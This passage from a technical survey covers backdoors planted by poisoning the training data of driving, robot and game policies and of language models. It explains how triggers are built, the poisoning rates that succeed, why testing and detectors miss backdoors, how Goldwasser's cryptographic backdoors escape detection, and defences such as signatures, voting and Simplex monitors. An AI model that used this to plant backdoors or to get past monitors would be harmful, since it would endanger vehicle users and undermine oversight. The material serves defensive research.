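
The hand-written lane keeper can show how a backdoor forms. Suppose that its camera also reports whether a certain marker is in view, with m = 1 if it is and m = 0 if not, and that training may use this information:

δ = −k₁e − k₂ψ + cm

In ordinary recordings the marker never appears, so m is always zero and c has no effect on the steering angle. Every value of c fits these recordings equally well. Now suppose that an intruder adds a few records in which m = 1 and the steering angle is 0.1 radians further to the left than the expert would have chosen. If the gains already match the expert's driving, the squared error on each of these records is

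(c − 0.1)²

and training moves c towards 0.1. The car then drives exactly as before unless the marker is in view, in which case it veers left.

If each poisoned record closes 2 percent of the remaining gap, 100 of them close 87 percent of it and 250 close more than 99 percent. The number of ordinary records doesn't matter, because they never move c back. The intruder settles the outcome by exploiting the same kind of freedom that training left in the robot that learned to stop at the 10-metre mark, where chance settled it.

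In real networks, the parameters that respond to the trigger usually also affect how the network handles normal inputs, so poisoning can damage normal performance, especially if the intruder alters a lot of data. But large networks often have enough spare capacity to keep normal and triggered behaviour separate. When Gu and colleagues examined backdoored networks that read traffic signs, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

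Poisoning without a trigger is easier to catch. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and others in which an attacker poisoned 10 percent of the training data and made a network misclassify one category 99 percent of the time. Any test on clean examples of that category would have exposed the attack.

### The first backdoors

Gu and colleagues demonstrated the idea in 2017, first on handwritten digits and then on American traffic signs. In their scenario, a customer sends a network's design to an outside company for training and accepts the trained network if it scores well on images the company has never seen. A dishonest company wants the network to pass this check but read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign carries a certain sticker.

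Researchers manipulated training data to make three networks misread stop signs as speed-limit signs when a sticker was present, using a different sticker for each network. With the sticker present, the networks misread between 90 and 94 percent of stop signs this way. On clean signs, the network trained on unaltered data was 90.0 percent accurate, and the other three were 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 percent accurate. A customer who looked only at those averages would probably have accepted them all. But the second network's accuracy on speed-limit signs had fallen from 88 to 76 percent, which checking each category separately would have shown. One of the networks also misread a photograph of a real stop sign with a sticker on it.

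Retraining greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of the backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The resulting network was 74.9 percent accurate on clean signs, slightly better than the 72.7 percent for one derived from a clean network. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for the one derived from a clean network.

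These networks only classify signs. Whether a car would drive through the junction depends on the rest of its software, which might also use a map or detect crossing traffic.

### Backdoors in policies that learn from rewards

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) extended backdoors to reinforcement learning in *TrojDRL*. They trained policies on six Atari games while altering some of the data passed between the game and the policy. After they changed 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025 percent, the policies chose the attacker's action 99 to 100 percent of the time when the trigger was on the screen.

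In the game Breakout, a policy trained on unpoisoned data lasted an average of 723 steps before losing a life with the trigger constantly present, and 613 without it. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so the trigger didn't disturb that policy. A poisoned policy lasted 660 steps without the trigger and 24 with it. The trigger was therefore not an ordinary adversarial input, which would have disturbed the unpoisoned policy too.

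The attack worked about as well when the intruder could change only the screen and the score during training, not the policy's actions. Even so, rewriting rewards during training requires a great deal of access. The games also offer only a few separate actions, such as left and right. Kiourti and colleagues thought a backdoor could also affect policies with continuous outputs, such as a steering angle, but had not shown it.

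Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (*SleeperNets*, 2024) found that the earlier method was unreliable outside Atari. In a simulated motorway merge, it produced the attacker's chosen action only 57 percent of the time. Their attack reached 100 percent there and in five other tasks, including a racing game and a simulated robot car. They also proved, for an idealised version of the attack, that the policy with the highest score in the poisoned training performs perfectly in the normal task and always obeys the trigger. A better learning algorithm would therefore learn the backdoor more exactly.

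That attack needs an intruder inside the computer that runs the training, who can read and partly rewrite each completed run. The 100 percent figures come from the best of several settings. At weaker settings on the motorway task, success ranged from 29 to 99 percent, so a real attacker might have to experiment. For the robot car, the poisoned policies earned on average 96.5 percent of an unpoisoned policy's score, but the standard deviation was 25 percentage points across only three training runs. This is weak evidence that a developer would see no difference. Rathbun and colleagues warn that the altered rewards can become unusually large, which could reveal the attack.

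### Driving and robot experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) attacked a policy trained by imitation to play a racing game from images. They added a visual trigger to 2.31 percent of the recorded images and left every recorded action as it was, so a reviewer looking for wrong actions would have found none. When the trigger was present, the trained policy accelerated in 96 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for a policy trained on unaltered data and shown the same images. Its score without the trigger was almost unchanged.

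A trigger can cause a high rate of wrong actions without wrecking the car. When the trigger appeared at 100 random moments in a race, the average score fell only from 833 to 795, because accelerating is often harmless and the policy could recover. The score collapsed when the attacker could read the policy's outputs during the race and use them to choose when to show the trigger. That attacker also inserted the trigger directly into the policy's input image, which is much easier than making something appear in front of a moving camera.

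Other recent work addresses this difficulty. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) argues that a pixel pattern is an unreliable trigger on a real road because its appearance changes as the car moves. It studies triggers based on how nearby vehicles drive, and reports that simple poisoning with such triggers causes many false activations. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) says that earlier studies let attackers control everything a robot senses, whereas a real attacker might be able to influence the camera image but not the robot's other measurements. Its attack, designed for that limit, worked on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot.

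*BadDreamer* (2026) poisons a driving system's world model, the network that predicts the next few moments of video for a separate planning network. The poisoned model leaves a delivery rider with a yellow helmet out of its predictions, so the planner receives no prediction of a rider to avoid. The attack succeeded end to end in 86.2 percent of cases. Poisoning had little effect on the average prediction error in clean scenes.

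A tampered simulator may be the most realistic way to attack a policy's training, since many developers train policies in simulators that other people wrote. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (*Beware Untrusted Simulators*, 2026) point out that such a simulator often has no access to the rewards, because the developer's own program calculates them. Earlier attacks needed to read or change the rewards, but theirs only alters how the simulated world responds to some of the policy's actions. They report the first backdoor to carry over from a simulator to a physical robot. In their demonstration, a small robot normally waits for another to cross an intersection, but when the trigger is present, it accelerates and crashes.

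The experiments with comparable figures are:

| Experiment | Task | Data altered | Normal performance | Attack success | Strongest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues | Six Atari games | 0.025% | About the same as an honest policy's | 99–100% | Intruder can rewrite rewards during training |
| Rathbun and colleagues, *SleeperNets* | Motorway merge | 0.5% | 99% of an honest policy's score | 100% | Intruder is inside the training computer |
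| Rathbun and colleagues, *SleeperNets* | Robot car | 0.5% | 96.5% of an honest policy's score | 100% | Same |
| Kalra and colleagues | Racing game | 2.31% | 99.7% of an honest policy's score | 96% | Full access to the dataset and the policy's input image |
| *BadDreamer* | Driving from predicted video | Up to 5% of fine-tuning samples | Similar prediction error | 86% | Access to the fine-tuning data |

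All five rows come from simulations or recorded data. Published experiments on drone flight policies seem rare or absent, so any figure for drones would be an extrapolation from cars, games and ground robots.

### Whether a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough

Measuring poisoned data as a percentage can make an attack look harder than it is. One percent of a very large dataset is a lot of material for an intruder to insert, and if attacks required a fixed percentage, they would become less practical as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of samples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant instead. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce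 gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The lane keeper example may explain why, since clean records had no effect on the coefficient c. The comparison is imperfect, though, because further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors in the language models, whereas more clean records would never have changed c.

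Redirecting a vehicle may take more than 250 recordings. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. To take a car to a chosen place, a policy must produce a suitable sequence of actions and correct for how the car responds. The network may also need many different examples of a trigger object on the road, because the object's appearance changes with distance, angle and light, while a trigger phrase is identical each time. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, because the policy generates new training data as it acts, and what it encounters depends on what it has already learned.

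Access to the training data also differs. Anybody can publish a web page that may end up in a language model's training text, but a car maker's recordings come mostly from its own fleet. On the other hand, datasets for control are often much smaller, so a given number of poisoned records makes up a larger share. The experiments on policies mostly varied the share of altered data rather than the size of the dataset, so we can't tell from them whether the number of poisoned records needed for an attack stays constant as the dataset grows.

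### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose a trigger requires 40 independent features of the scene to coincide, each of which is present half the time. A random test contains the trigger with probability

1/2⁴⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³

A billion random tests then have a chance of about

10⁹ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 0.0009

or 0.1 percent, of meeting it even once. A 95 percent chance would take about 3.3 trillion tests. At a thousand tests a second, that is more than a century.

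By the rule of three, a billion tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a billion, but that bound doesn't apply if someone deliberately presents the trigger.

Holding back part of the dataset for testing may not help either. If the intruder poisoned the data before the developer divided it, the held-back part also contains the trigger, and the recorded actions serve as the correct answers. In Kalra and colleagues' racing game, the recorded driver was accelerating in every altered image. A policy that had learned to accelerate at the trigger would get all those images right and might score slightly higher than one that had not.

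Neuron coverage by itself is a poor way to detect tampering. Neurons that respond only to a trigger stay inactive in clean tests, but standard tests also leave some neurons inactive in untampered networks. Detection therefore needs more specialised methods.

The figure of 0.1 percent assumes that only the exact trigger has any effect, which is often untrue of physical triggers. The poisoned world model in *BadDreamer* also responded to 24.6 percent of riders in blue clothes and 31.4 percent of yellow bicycles. A tester who ran 100 scenes with riders in blue would see about 25 suspicious responses. Backdoors that respond to near matches are easier to find, provided that the tests include one and somebody investigates the failures instead of just retraining. The assumption is more realistic for an exact digital pattern that never occurs in nature.

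### The record of real cases

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which poisoned training data redirected a vehicle or weapon in service. In the experiments above, researchers poisoned systems they controlled. Even for language models, Souly and colleagues stress that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether their backdoors survive later safety training. Investigators attributed the Tempe accident and the Patriot shootdowns to design faults and human decisions, without invoking sabotage.

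The lack of confirmed data poisoning cases is only modest evidence that none has happened. Armed forces have good reasons not to publish one. A civil investigator could also miss one, because a car that fails to brake for a cyclist looks much the same whether its perception was poor or somebody had poisoned its training data.

An investigator with the car's recorded images could rerun them through the exact version of the network the car used, editing out one object at a time. If removing a harmless sticker restored normal braking, the sticker would be the likely cause. That would not prove sabotage, since networks also learn misleading cues by accident. To tell sabotage from accident, the investigator would need the original training data and a record of who had changed it.

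## Can manipulation be detected or ruled out?

Defence against sabotage has to begin when developers collect the training data, because a record of who changed the data must exist before anyone suspects sabotage. During training, developers can limit the influence of any one example, and a buyer can later inspect the finished network. In some cases, engineers can prove that no trigger leads to harm, even if they don't know whether the network contains one.

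### Hashes, signatures and access control

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide to protecting training data, with the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide mostly recommends tools that also protect ordinary software.

One of these is the cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Altering a single steering angle in a recording changes the code, and there is no known practical way to produce a second file with the same code. If a developer stores the hash when a recording arrives and computes it again before training, comparing the two will reveal any alteration made in between. An intruder who can replace both the recording and the stored hash can hide the change. A digital signature prevents this because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, although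 anyone can check it. The guide recommends that developers sign the original data and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision. It also recommends access controls and a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them.

These measures do not help if the data were poisoned before they were signed, for example by an intruder who altered images inside the recording vehicle. An employee with a valid key can also sign a poisoned revision, though the ledger will record whose key was used. In reinforcement learning, much of the training data comes from a simulator, so the simulator's code needs the same protection as the recordings.

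Developers can also sign the file that contains a policy's parameters, and the vehicle's computer can check the signature before loading it. This stops an intruder from swapping the network during an update or editing its parameters after release. However, a network that acquired a backdoor in training still gets a valid signature. For networks bought from a supplier, the NSA guide advises customers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. An honest supplier could still issue this certificate for data that had been compromised without its knowledge.

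### How detectors inspect a trained network

The poisoned lane keeper from the last section shows what a detector looks for. Its steering law was

δ = −k₁e − k₂ψ + cm

where m is 1 if a certain marker is in view, and poisoning had pushed c to 0.1.

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, searches for a small change to the input that pushes the output the same way whatever else is in view. Here, switching m from 0 to 1 turns the wheels by 0.1 radians at every position in the lane. For a network that reads images, the program looks for a pattern t that minimises

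Σ loss(N(xᵢ + t), target) + λ · size(t)

The first term is small if adding t to each clean image xᵢ produces the suspected target output, and the second penalises large patterns. Producing that output from an untampered network usually takes a large pattern, so a very small one that works on nearly every image is suspicious.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that small patches can also act like triggers in object detectors that have not been tampered with, causing errors more than half the time. Reconstructions of real triggers are often imperfect and work only 50 to 70 percent of the time, so they are hard to tell apart from these patches. ODSCAN, a tool designed for this problem, was correct about 94 percent of the time on 594 object detectors, compared with 61 percent for methods adapted from image classification.

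Weight analysis examines a network's parameters without running it. Researchers collect many networks, some with backdoors and some without, and compute statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the largest value, to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) found that in backdoored image classifiers, the final layer's weights for the attacker's chosen category are higher on average than those for the other categories. This is probably because the network has to assign almost any image containing the trigger to that category.

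*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a linear classifier directly to a network's weights. Renumbering the neurons in a layer reorders the weights without changing the network's behaviour, so the method can sort the weights before classifying them.

Weight analysis is fast, but it gets harder as networks grow. If the small neural lane keeper's 4,417 parameters were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 200 unmanipulated parameters would be at least 0.1 from zero, so a manipulated value of 0.1 would not stand out. Reese and colleagues likewise found that detection became less accurate as models grew, although they caution that other factors changed too.

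### What TrojAI measured

TrojAI was a research programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2020, it gave teams a series of challenges in which their detectors had to pick out the backdoored networks from a mixed set. The main score, called AUC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Results from five rounds were:

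| Round | Weight statistics | Linear weight classifier | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Hostile network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

The reinforcement learning scores are encouraging for control policies, but those policies acted in simple simulated worlds. Object detection is closer to what a car's camera system does, and there the linear classifier was barely better than guessing.

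Detectors that do well on average can also do poorly on some kinds of cases. In an October 2024 round with simulated robots, the eight best detectors had a mean AUC of 0.95. They correctly judged 94 percent of the policies that succeeded at their task less than 98.5 percent of the time, but 84 percent of those that succeeded more often. In another round, detectors were right in only 29 percent of the 17 cases that involved one trigger pattern, compared with 88 percent of the other 799. An attacker needs only one pattern that works, although 17 cases are too few to give a precise figure for this one.

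Detectors often performed worse on unfamiliar networks. TrojAI's evaluators tested detectors built for one of three image classification rounds on the other two. The detectors one team built for the third round did well on it but poorly on the second and fourth. Some teams' later detectors did better on other rounds. A new trigger does not always hurt performance, since a weight classifier trained on small networks with one trigger scored up to 0.99 on similar networks with another. Changing the task or the kind of network seems to matter more. On language models, detectors reached 1.00 in an April 2024 round with only 12 models, but stayed below 0.6 in a different round that October.

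AUC is not a detection rate, and even a good detector may raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a buyer sets the alarm threshold so that the detector catches 95 percent of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. If half the networks have backdoors, 95 percent of the alarms are correct. If only one network in 1,000 has a backdoor, checking 1,000 networks produces about 50 false alarms and one correct one.

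Some of those false alarms may still be worth investigating, because an unintended swerve is as dangerous to passengers as a deliberate one. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", patterns that control a network no one has tampered with because it learned a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. In the lane keeper, training on clean recordings never changes c, so a policy trained only on them keeps c's initial value and may also swerve at the marker.

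### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Better detectors may not solve the problem, because some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer could use digital signatures to add one to any model.

In outline, the trainer adds a signature check to an honest model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature. If the signature is valid for the message, the model gives an output the trainer chose. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest model. The trainer holds the secret key, so they can turn any ordinary input into a trigger by writing a valid signature into it. Anyone else who found a trigger would have forged a signature, and the security of digital signatures rests on the assumption that nobody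 can do this in a practical amount of time.

"Undetectable" therefore has a precise meaning. Let a test be any program with a practical running time that examines a model and answers "backdoored" or "clean". A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

| P("backdoored", given a backdoored model) − P("backdoored", given an honest model) |

is negligibly small. In the construction for any model, the test may only submit inputs and look at outputs. This is called black-box access. Somebody who can read the parameters might notice the signature check.

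Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result for a narrower class of models, those that learn over random features. Such a model transforms its input with randomly chosen coefficients, then trains only on the results. A dishonest trainer can choose the supposedly random coefficients so that they contain a backdoor, and nobody can detect it even with the complete model and its training data. This white-box result does not cover deep networks trained in the usual way, where training adjusts every layer. For ordinary control policies, the work shows that input-output testing cannot rule out a backdoor but leaves open whether inspecting the parameters can.

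Triggering such a backdoor through a vehicle's camera would also be difficult. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, and a single wrong bit makes it invalid, so glare or motion blur would easily corrupt it. An attacker could deliver the signature much more easily to a policy that receives digital messages, for instance over a radio link.

Whether manipulation can be detected also depends on what the attacker controls. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. The network has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. If it can learn this from 250 examples, a defender with 250 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, as a secure signature scheme would be,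 the network will not learn it either. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded or failed together.

The defender still needs labelled examples of the trigger, which may be impossible to obtain before an attack. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. Still, it suggests that a dishonest supplier who delivers a finished network is more dangerous than an intruder who can only mislabel some of the data.

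### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Reese and colleagues credit work by Goldwasser and others with showing that this could be practical. The classical steering law is a convenient example because it is linear, which means that for any shifts r and s,

δ(e, ψ) = δ(e + r, ψ + s) − δ(r, s)

Suppose a network reproduces this law except at a few secret combinations of position and heading, where it steers hard left. To find δ(e, ψ), the defender picks r and s at random, queries the network for the two values on the right-hand side and subtracts, rather than querying it for δ(e, ψ) directly. If the secret combinations make up a millionth of all inputs and the shifts are spread widely enough, each query has about a one in a million chance of hitting one of them. The result is then wrong about two times in a million,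 even when the car is exactly at a secret combination. This works only because the correct behaviour is known to be linear, and steering from camera images has no such simple structure.

Another approach is to filter the observations. If m is always zero in clean driving, a filter can set it to zero before the policy receives it, so the value of c no longer matters. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues developed a provable defence of this kind for reinforcement learning, which *PolicyGuard* (2026) cites. The guarantee holds only if the trigger uses features that normal observations lack. The defender also needs enough clean experience to learn what is normal, and the filter may remove something unusual that the policy should react to.

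Most repair methods have no guarantee. One of TrojAI's teams retrained suspect networks on randomly labelled data until they lost both their task and any backdoor, then trained them on the task again with a small set of correct examples. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the trigger's success it removed by the share of normal accuracy it kept. A repair that reduces the trigger's success from 100 to 10 percent and accuracy from 95 to 90 percent scores 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85.

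On traffic sign classifiers, removing some of the weights scored 0.52. Correcting the network's internal signals as it ran scored above 0.9, but that method was trained on 288 similar networks, half of them with known backdoors. Reese and colleagues still call complete backdoor removal an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### Certified resistance by voting

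Developers can also train in a way that limits the effect of poisoned data from the start. Suppose that a developer divides the recordings into 1,000 separate portions, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on whether to brake. The result is 560 votes for braking and 440 against. Each recording belongs to only one portion, so inserting or deleting one can change at most one vote. If an attacker changes 59 votes, the result is

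560 − 59 = 501 to 440 + 59 = 499

and the car still brakes. No set of 59 inserted or deleted recordings can alter the decision, however cleverly the attacker chose them. With 60, the vote could be tied.

Each recording's own content must determine which portion it goes into, for instance through its hash. Otherwise, inserting one recording could move all the later ones into different portions. Altering a recording counts as deleting the old version and inserting a new one, which may affect two models, so the same vote is guaranteed to withstand only 29 altered recordings.

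Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. Certifying a decision against 250 inserted recordings would take a vote of at least 751 to 249 among 1,000 models. Such strong agreement is hard to achieve when each model trains on only a thousandth of the data, which is 100 drives if the developer has recorded 100,000. The vehicle must also run all 1,000 models for every decision.

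For a vehicle, the closest vote determines the guarantee. A ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second involves 6,000 votes. If the closest is 510 to 490, ten poisoned recordings might change that decision, and the car would then enter states it would not otherwise have reached. Certifying each decision separately does not show how much harm that would do.

*COPA* (2022) addresses data poisoning in offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded actions and rewards. It offers three ways to combine separately trained policies and provides two guarantees for each. The first is that the chosen action in a given state will stay the same despite limited poisoning. The second is a lower limit on the total reward, which accounts for the new states that a changed action could lead to. This limit is useful for safety only if the reward reflects safety well, and many of the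 driving rewards in the research that Knox and colleagues reviewed treated a crash as a modest loss. *COPA* also advises users to check whether the limits it assumes on the attacker fit their own situation.

### What a proof rules out

Voting protects a decision from a limited number of changes to the data, whereas a sound proof about the closed loop can protect against unlimited changes to the parameters. The verifier works with the parameters as they are, whether training, chance or an intruder set them. If the proof shows that the car stays in its lane for every input in a set, no trigger in that set can make it leave.

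In the lane keeper, the marker is either in view (m = 1) or not (m = 0). If it stays in view, the poisoned car settles where −k₁e + c = 0. With k₁ = 0.01 and c = 0.1, that is 10 metres from the centre of the lane. A verifier that allows m to be 0 or 1 will find this failure without any information about poisoning. But if the engineers assumed that m is always 0, the poisoned policy passes just as an unpoisoned one would.

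The same limit applies to proofs that replace the camera with an image generator. If the generator never draws a certain sticker on the road, the proof doesn't rule out a backdoor that responds to it. Proofs are therefore most useful against tampering when a policy has a few numerical inputs with known ranges, as the ACAS Xu networks do, and the verifier can cover every combination.

An attacker might also target the proof by moving a lane boundary in the specification or narrowing the range of starting states, which could let a dangerous policy pass. Engineers should sign the specification and the plant model as well as the policy, and check that the vehicle loads exactly the parameters they verified. An attacker can also hide misbehaviour in rounding, as Szász and colleagues did, so the proof has to cover the arithmetic of the computer that will run the policy.

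A safety proof also does not prevent an attacker from causing outcomes that the specification permits. For example, an attacker could make a delivery robot park in the wrong bay without breaking a rule against collisions. Ruling this out requires a proof that the robot reaches the correct destination, and that destination must come from a source the attacker cannot influence.

### Testing battlefield AI under attack

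For military systems with several sensors and changing surroundings, most of the evidence will have to come from red teams, groups of people who try to break the systems. DARPA, the American military research agency, is building one in a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reports that the team is to assess autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years.

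DARPA says that researchers have mostly tested poisoning and other attacks on AI in simulation or under physical conditions far cleaner than a battlefield. It considers the operational risks to deployed systems largely unknown. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in a DARPA article that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine different attack methods to cause real harm.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes the test systems, including a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors, so fooling one camera may not be enough. DARPA will also vary how much the team knows about each system, which should show how far secrecy protects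 it. DARPA does not appear to have published any results, so there is no public figure for how often such attacks succeed against a military vehicle in realistic conditions.

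## Can a simpler, verified system keep an unproven policy safe?

Most learned policies are too large, or depend too much on cameras, for anyone to prove them safe. A policy may also contain an undiscovered fault or backdoor. Engineers can put a small, trusted system between the policy and the vehicle to override dangerous commands. This is called run-time assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, treats run-time assurance as a practical complement to testing and proof while complete verification of realistic systems remains infeasible. NASA's F-15 team used the same approach when it added a limiter to its neural flight controls.

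### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. It consists of an unproven controller that performs well, a backup controller simple enough to verify, a monitor that checks the vehicle's state, and a rule for switching to the backup.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They run the fast one with a time limit and check that its output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the output is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead. A small verified routine prevents the fast program from adding, deleting or changing entries. The final output is then correct whatever the fast program does.

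A monitor can check whether the backup could still recover the vehicle after a steering command, and reject the command if not, even though it usually can't tell whether the command is correct. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

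A vehicle that hasn't crashed may already be unable to avoid crashing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which no controller can stop in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the vehicle within the set of states from which the backup can still prevent a crash. Engineers can compute this set in advance for simple vehicles. For complex ones, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and switch to the backup just before the manoeuvre would fail. The simulation becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

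The safety argument does not depend on how the unproven controller works, so engineers do not have to repeat it when they retrain the policy. It also covers a backdoor in the policy, as long as the trigger does not deceive the monitor's own sensors. However, Sha requires proof that faults in the unproven software cannot corrupt or delay the simple controller. If both run on one computer, a policy that crashes the computer also disables the backup. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) explores a variant that uses checks during operation instead of requiring a backup verified in advance.

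### A braking guard

Suppose a learned policy drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take half a second to respond. The guard must act at a distance of

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

This assumes the car keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the policy can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until the brakes respond, the car reaches 21 metres per second and needs about 54 metres to stop. The switching rule therefore has to allow for the worst command the policy could give.

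Now suppose that the speed is constant but the sensor overstates the distance by 10 metres. When the guard reads 50 metres, the obstacle is only 40 metres away. The car covers 10 metres during the delay and has 30 left for braking, so it hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 metres per second

or 36 kilometres an hour. The guard did exactly what its designers intended, and their proof contained no mistake except the assumption that the distance was right. The guarantee therefore depends on trusted sensing. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 10 metres, they can make the guard act at 60. But no margin helps if the sensor misses the obstacle completely.

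### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the policy's whole command, which can make the intervention abrupt. A filter based on a control barrier function looks for the safe command closest to the one the policy gave. The barrier function h must satisfy the condition that proves safety:

minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −αh

If h is the distance d to a wall and the command is a speed, the filter passes any speed up to αd unchanged and reduces higher ones to αd.

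This simple filter assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. A car that follows the limit v = αd has to slow down at a rate of αv. With α at 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, that rate is 20 metres per second squared, but the brakes can deliver only 5. Setting α to 0.25 lowers the rate to 5, but the filter then starts to slow the car 80 metres from the wall, whereas hard braking without a delay needs only 40. A better barrier function takes speed into account, for example h = d − v²/(2 × 5), but such functions are hard to find for vehicles with many state variables.

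Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid much of this difficulty by simulating a backup manoeuvre and blending it with the pilot's command:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated manoeuvre, and β sets how sharply the filter intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control, but λ rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup takes over.

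The filter was tested in September 2024 on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that has also flown learned policies. A human pilot tried to break the limits. In 14 tests over five flights, the aircraft stayed above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and out of the forbidden airspace. But it exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modeled ones.

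Singletary and colleagues also found that the filter began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft moved gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stronger intervention would reduce these oscillations but leave the pilot with less control. The formal guarantee applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind.

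These flights tested only the filter, because no learned policy was flying the aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier applied a related filter to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, on a simulated X-62A.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether the policy's inputs resemble its training data. One simple detector scores how much each camera image differs from typical training images and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The vehicle can then slow down or switch to its backup before the policy makes a mistake.

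Suppose that the scores of familiar images follow a normal distribution, and that images from a snowstorm score four standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. At ten images a second, two possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above average | False alarms on familiar images | Snow images detected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 49 an hour | 84% |
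| 5 | About one every 97 hours | 16% |

With the higher threshold, the detector raises almost no false alarms but misses most of the snow. It checks many images during a snowstorm, but successive images look alike, so it may miss the snow repeatedly.

Engineers can measure a detector's false alarms on ordinary drives, but they can measure its misses only on the kinds of unfamiliar image they have collected. They can't infer from its detection rate for snow how well it recognises floods. A small sticker that triggers a backdoor might barely change the detector's score. An image can also look familiar when the situation is dangerous, or strange when it is harmless, so a detector is a weaker safeguard than a guard that checks distance and speed.

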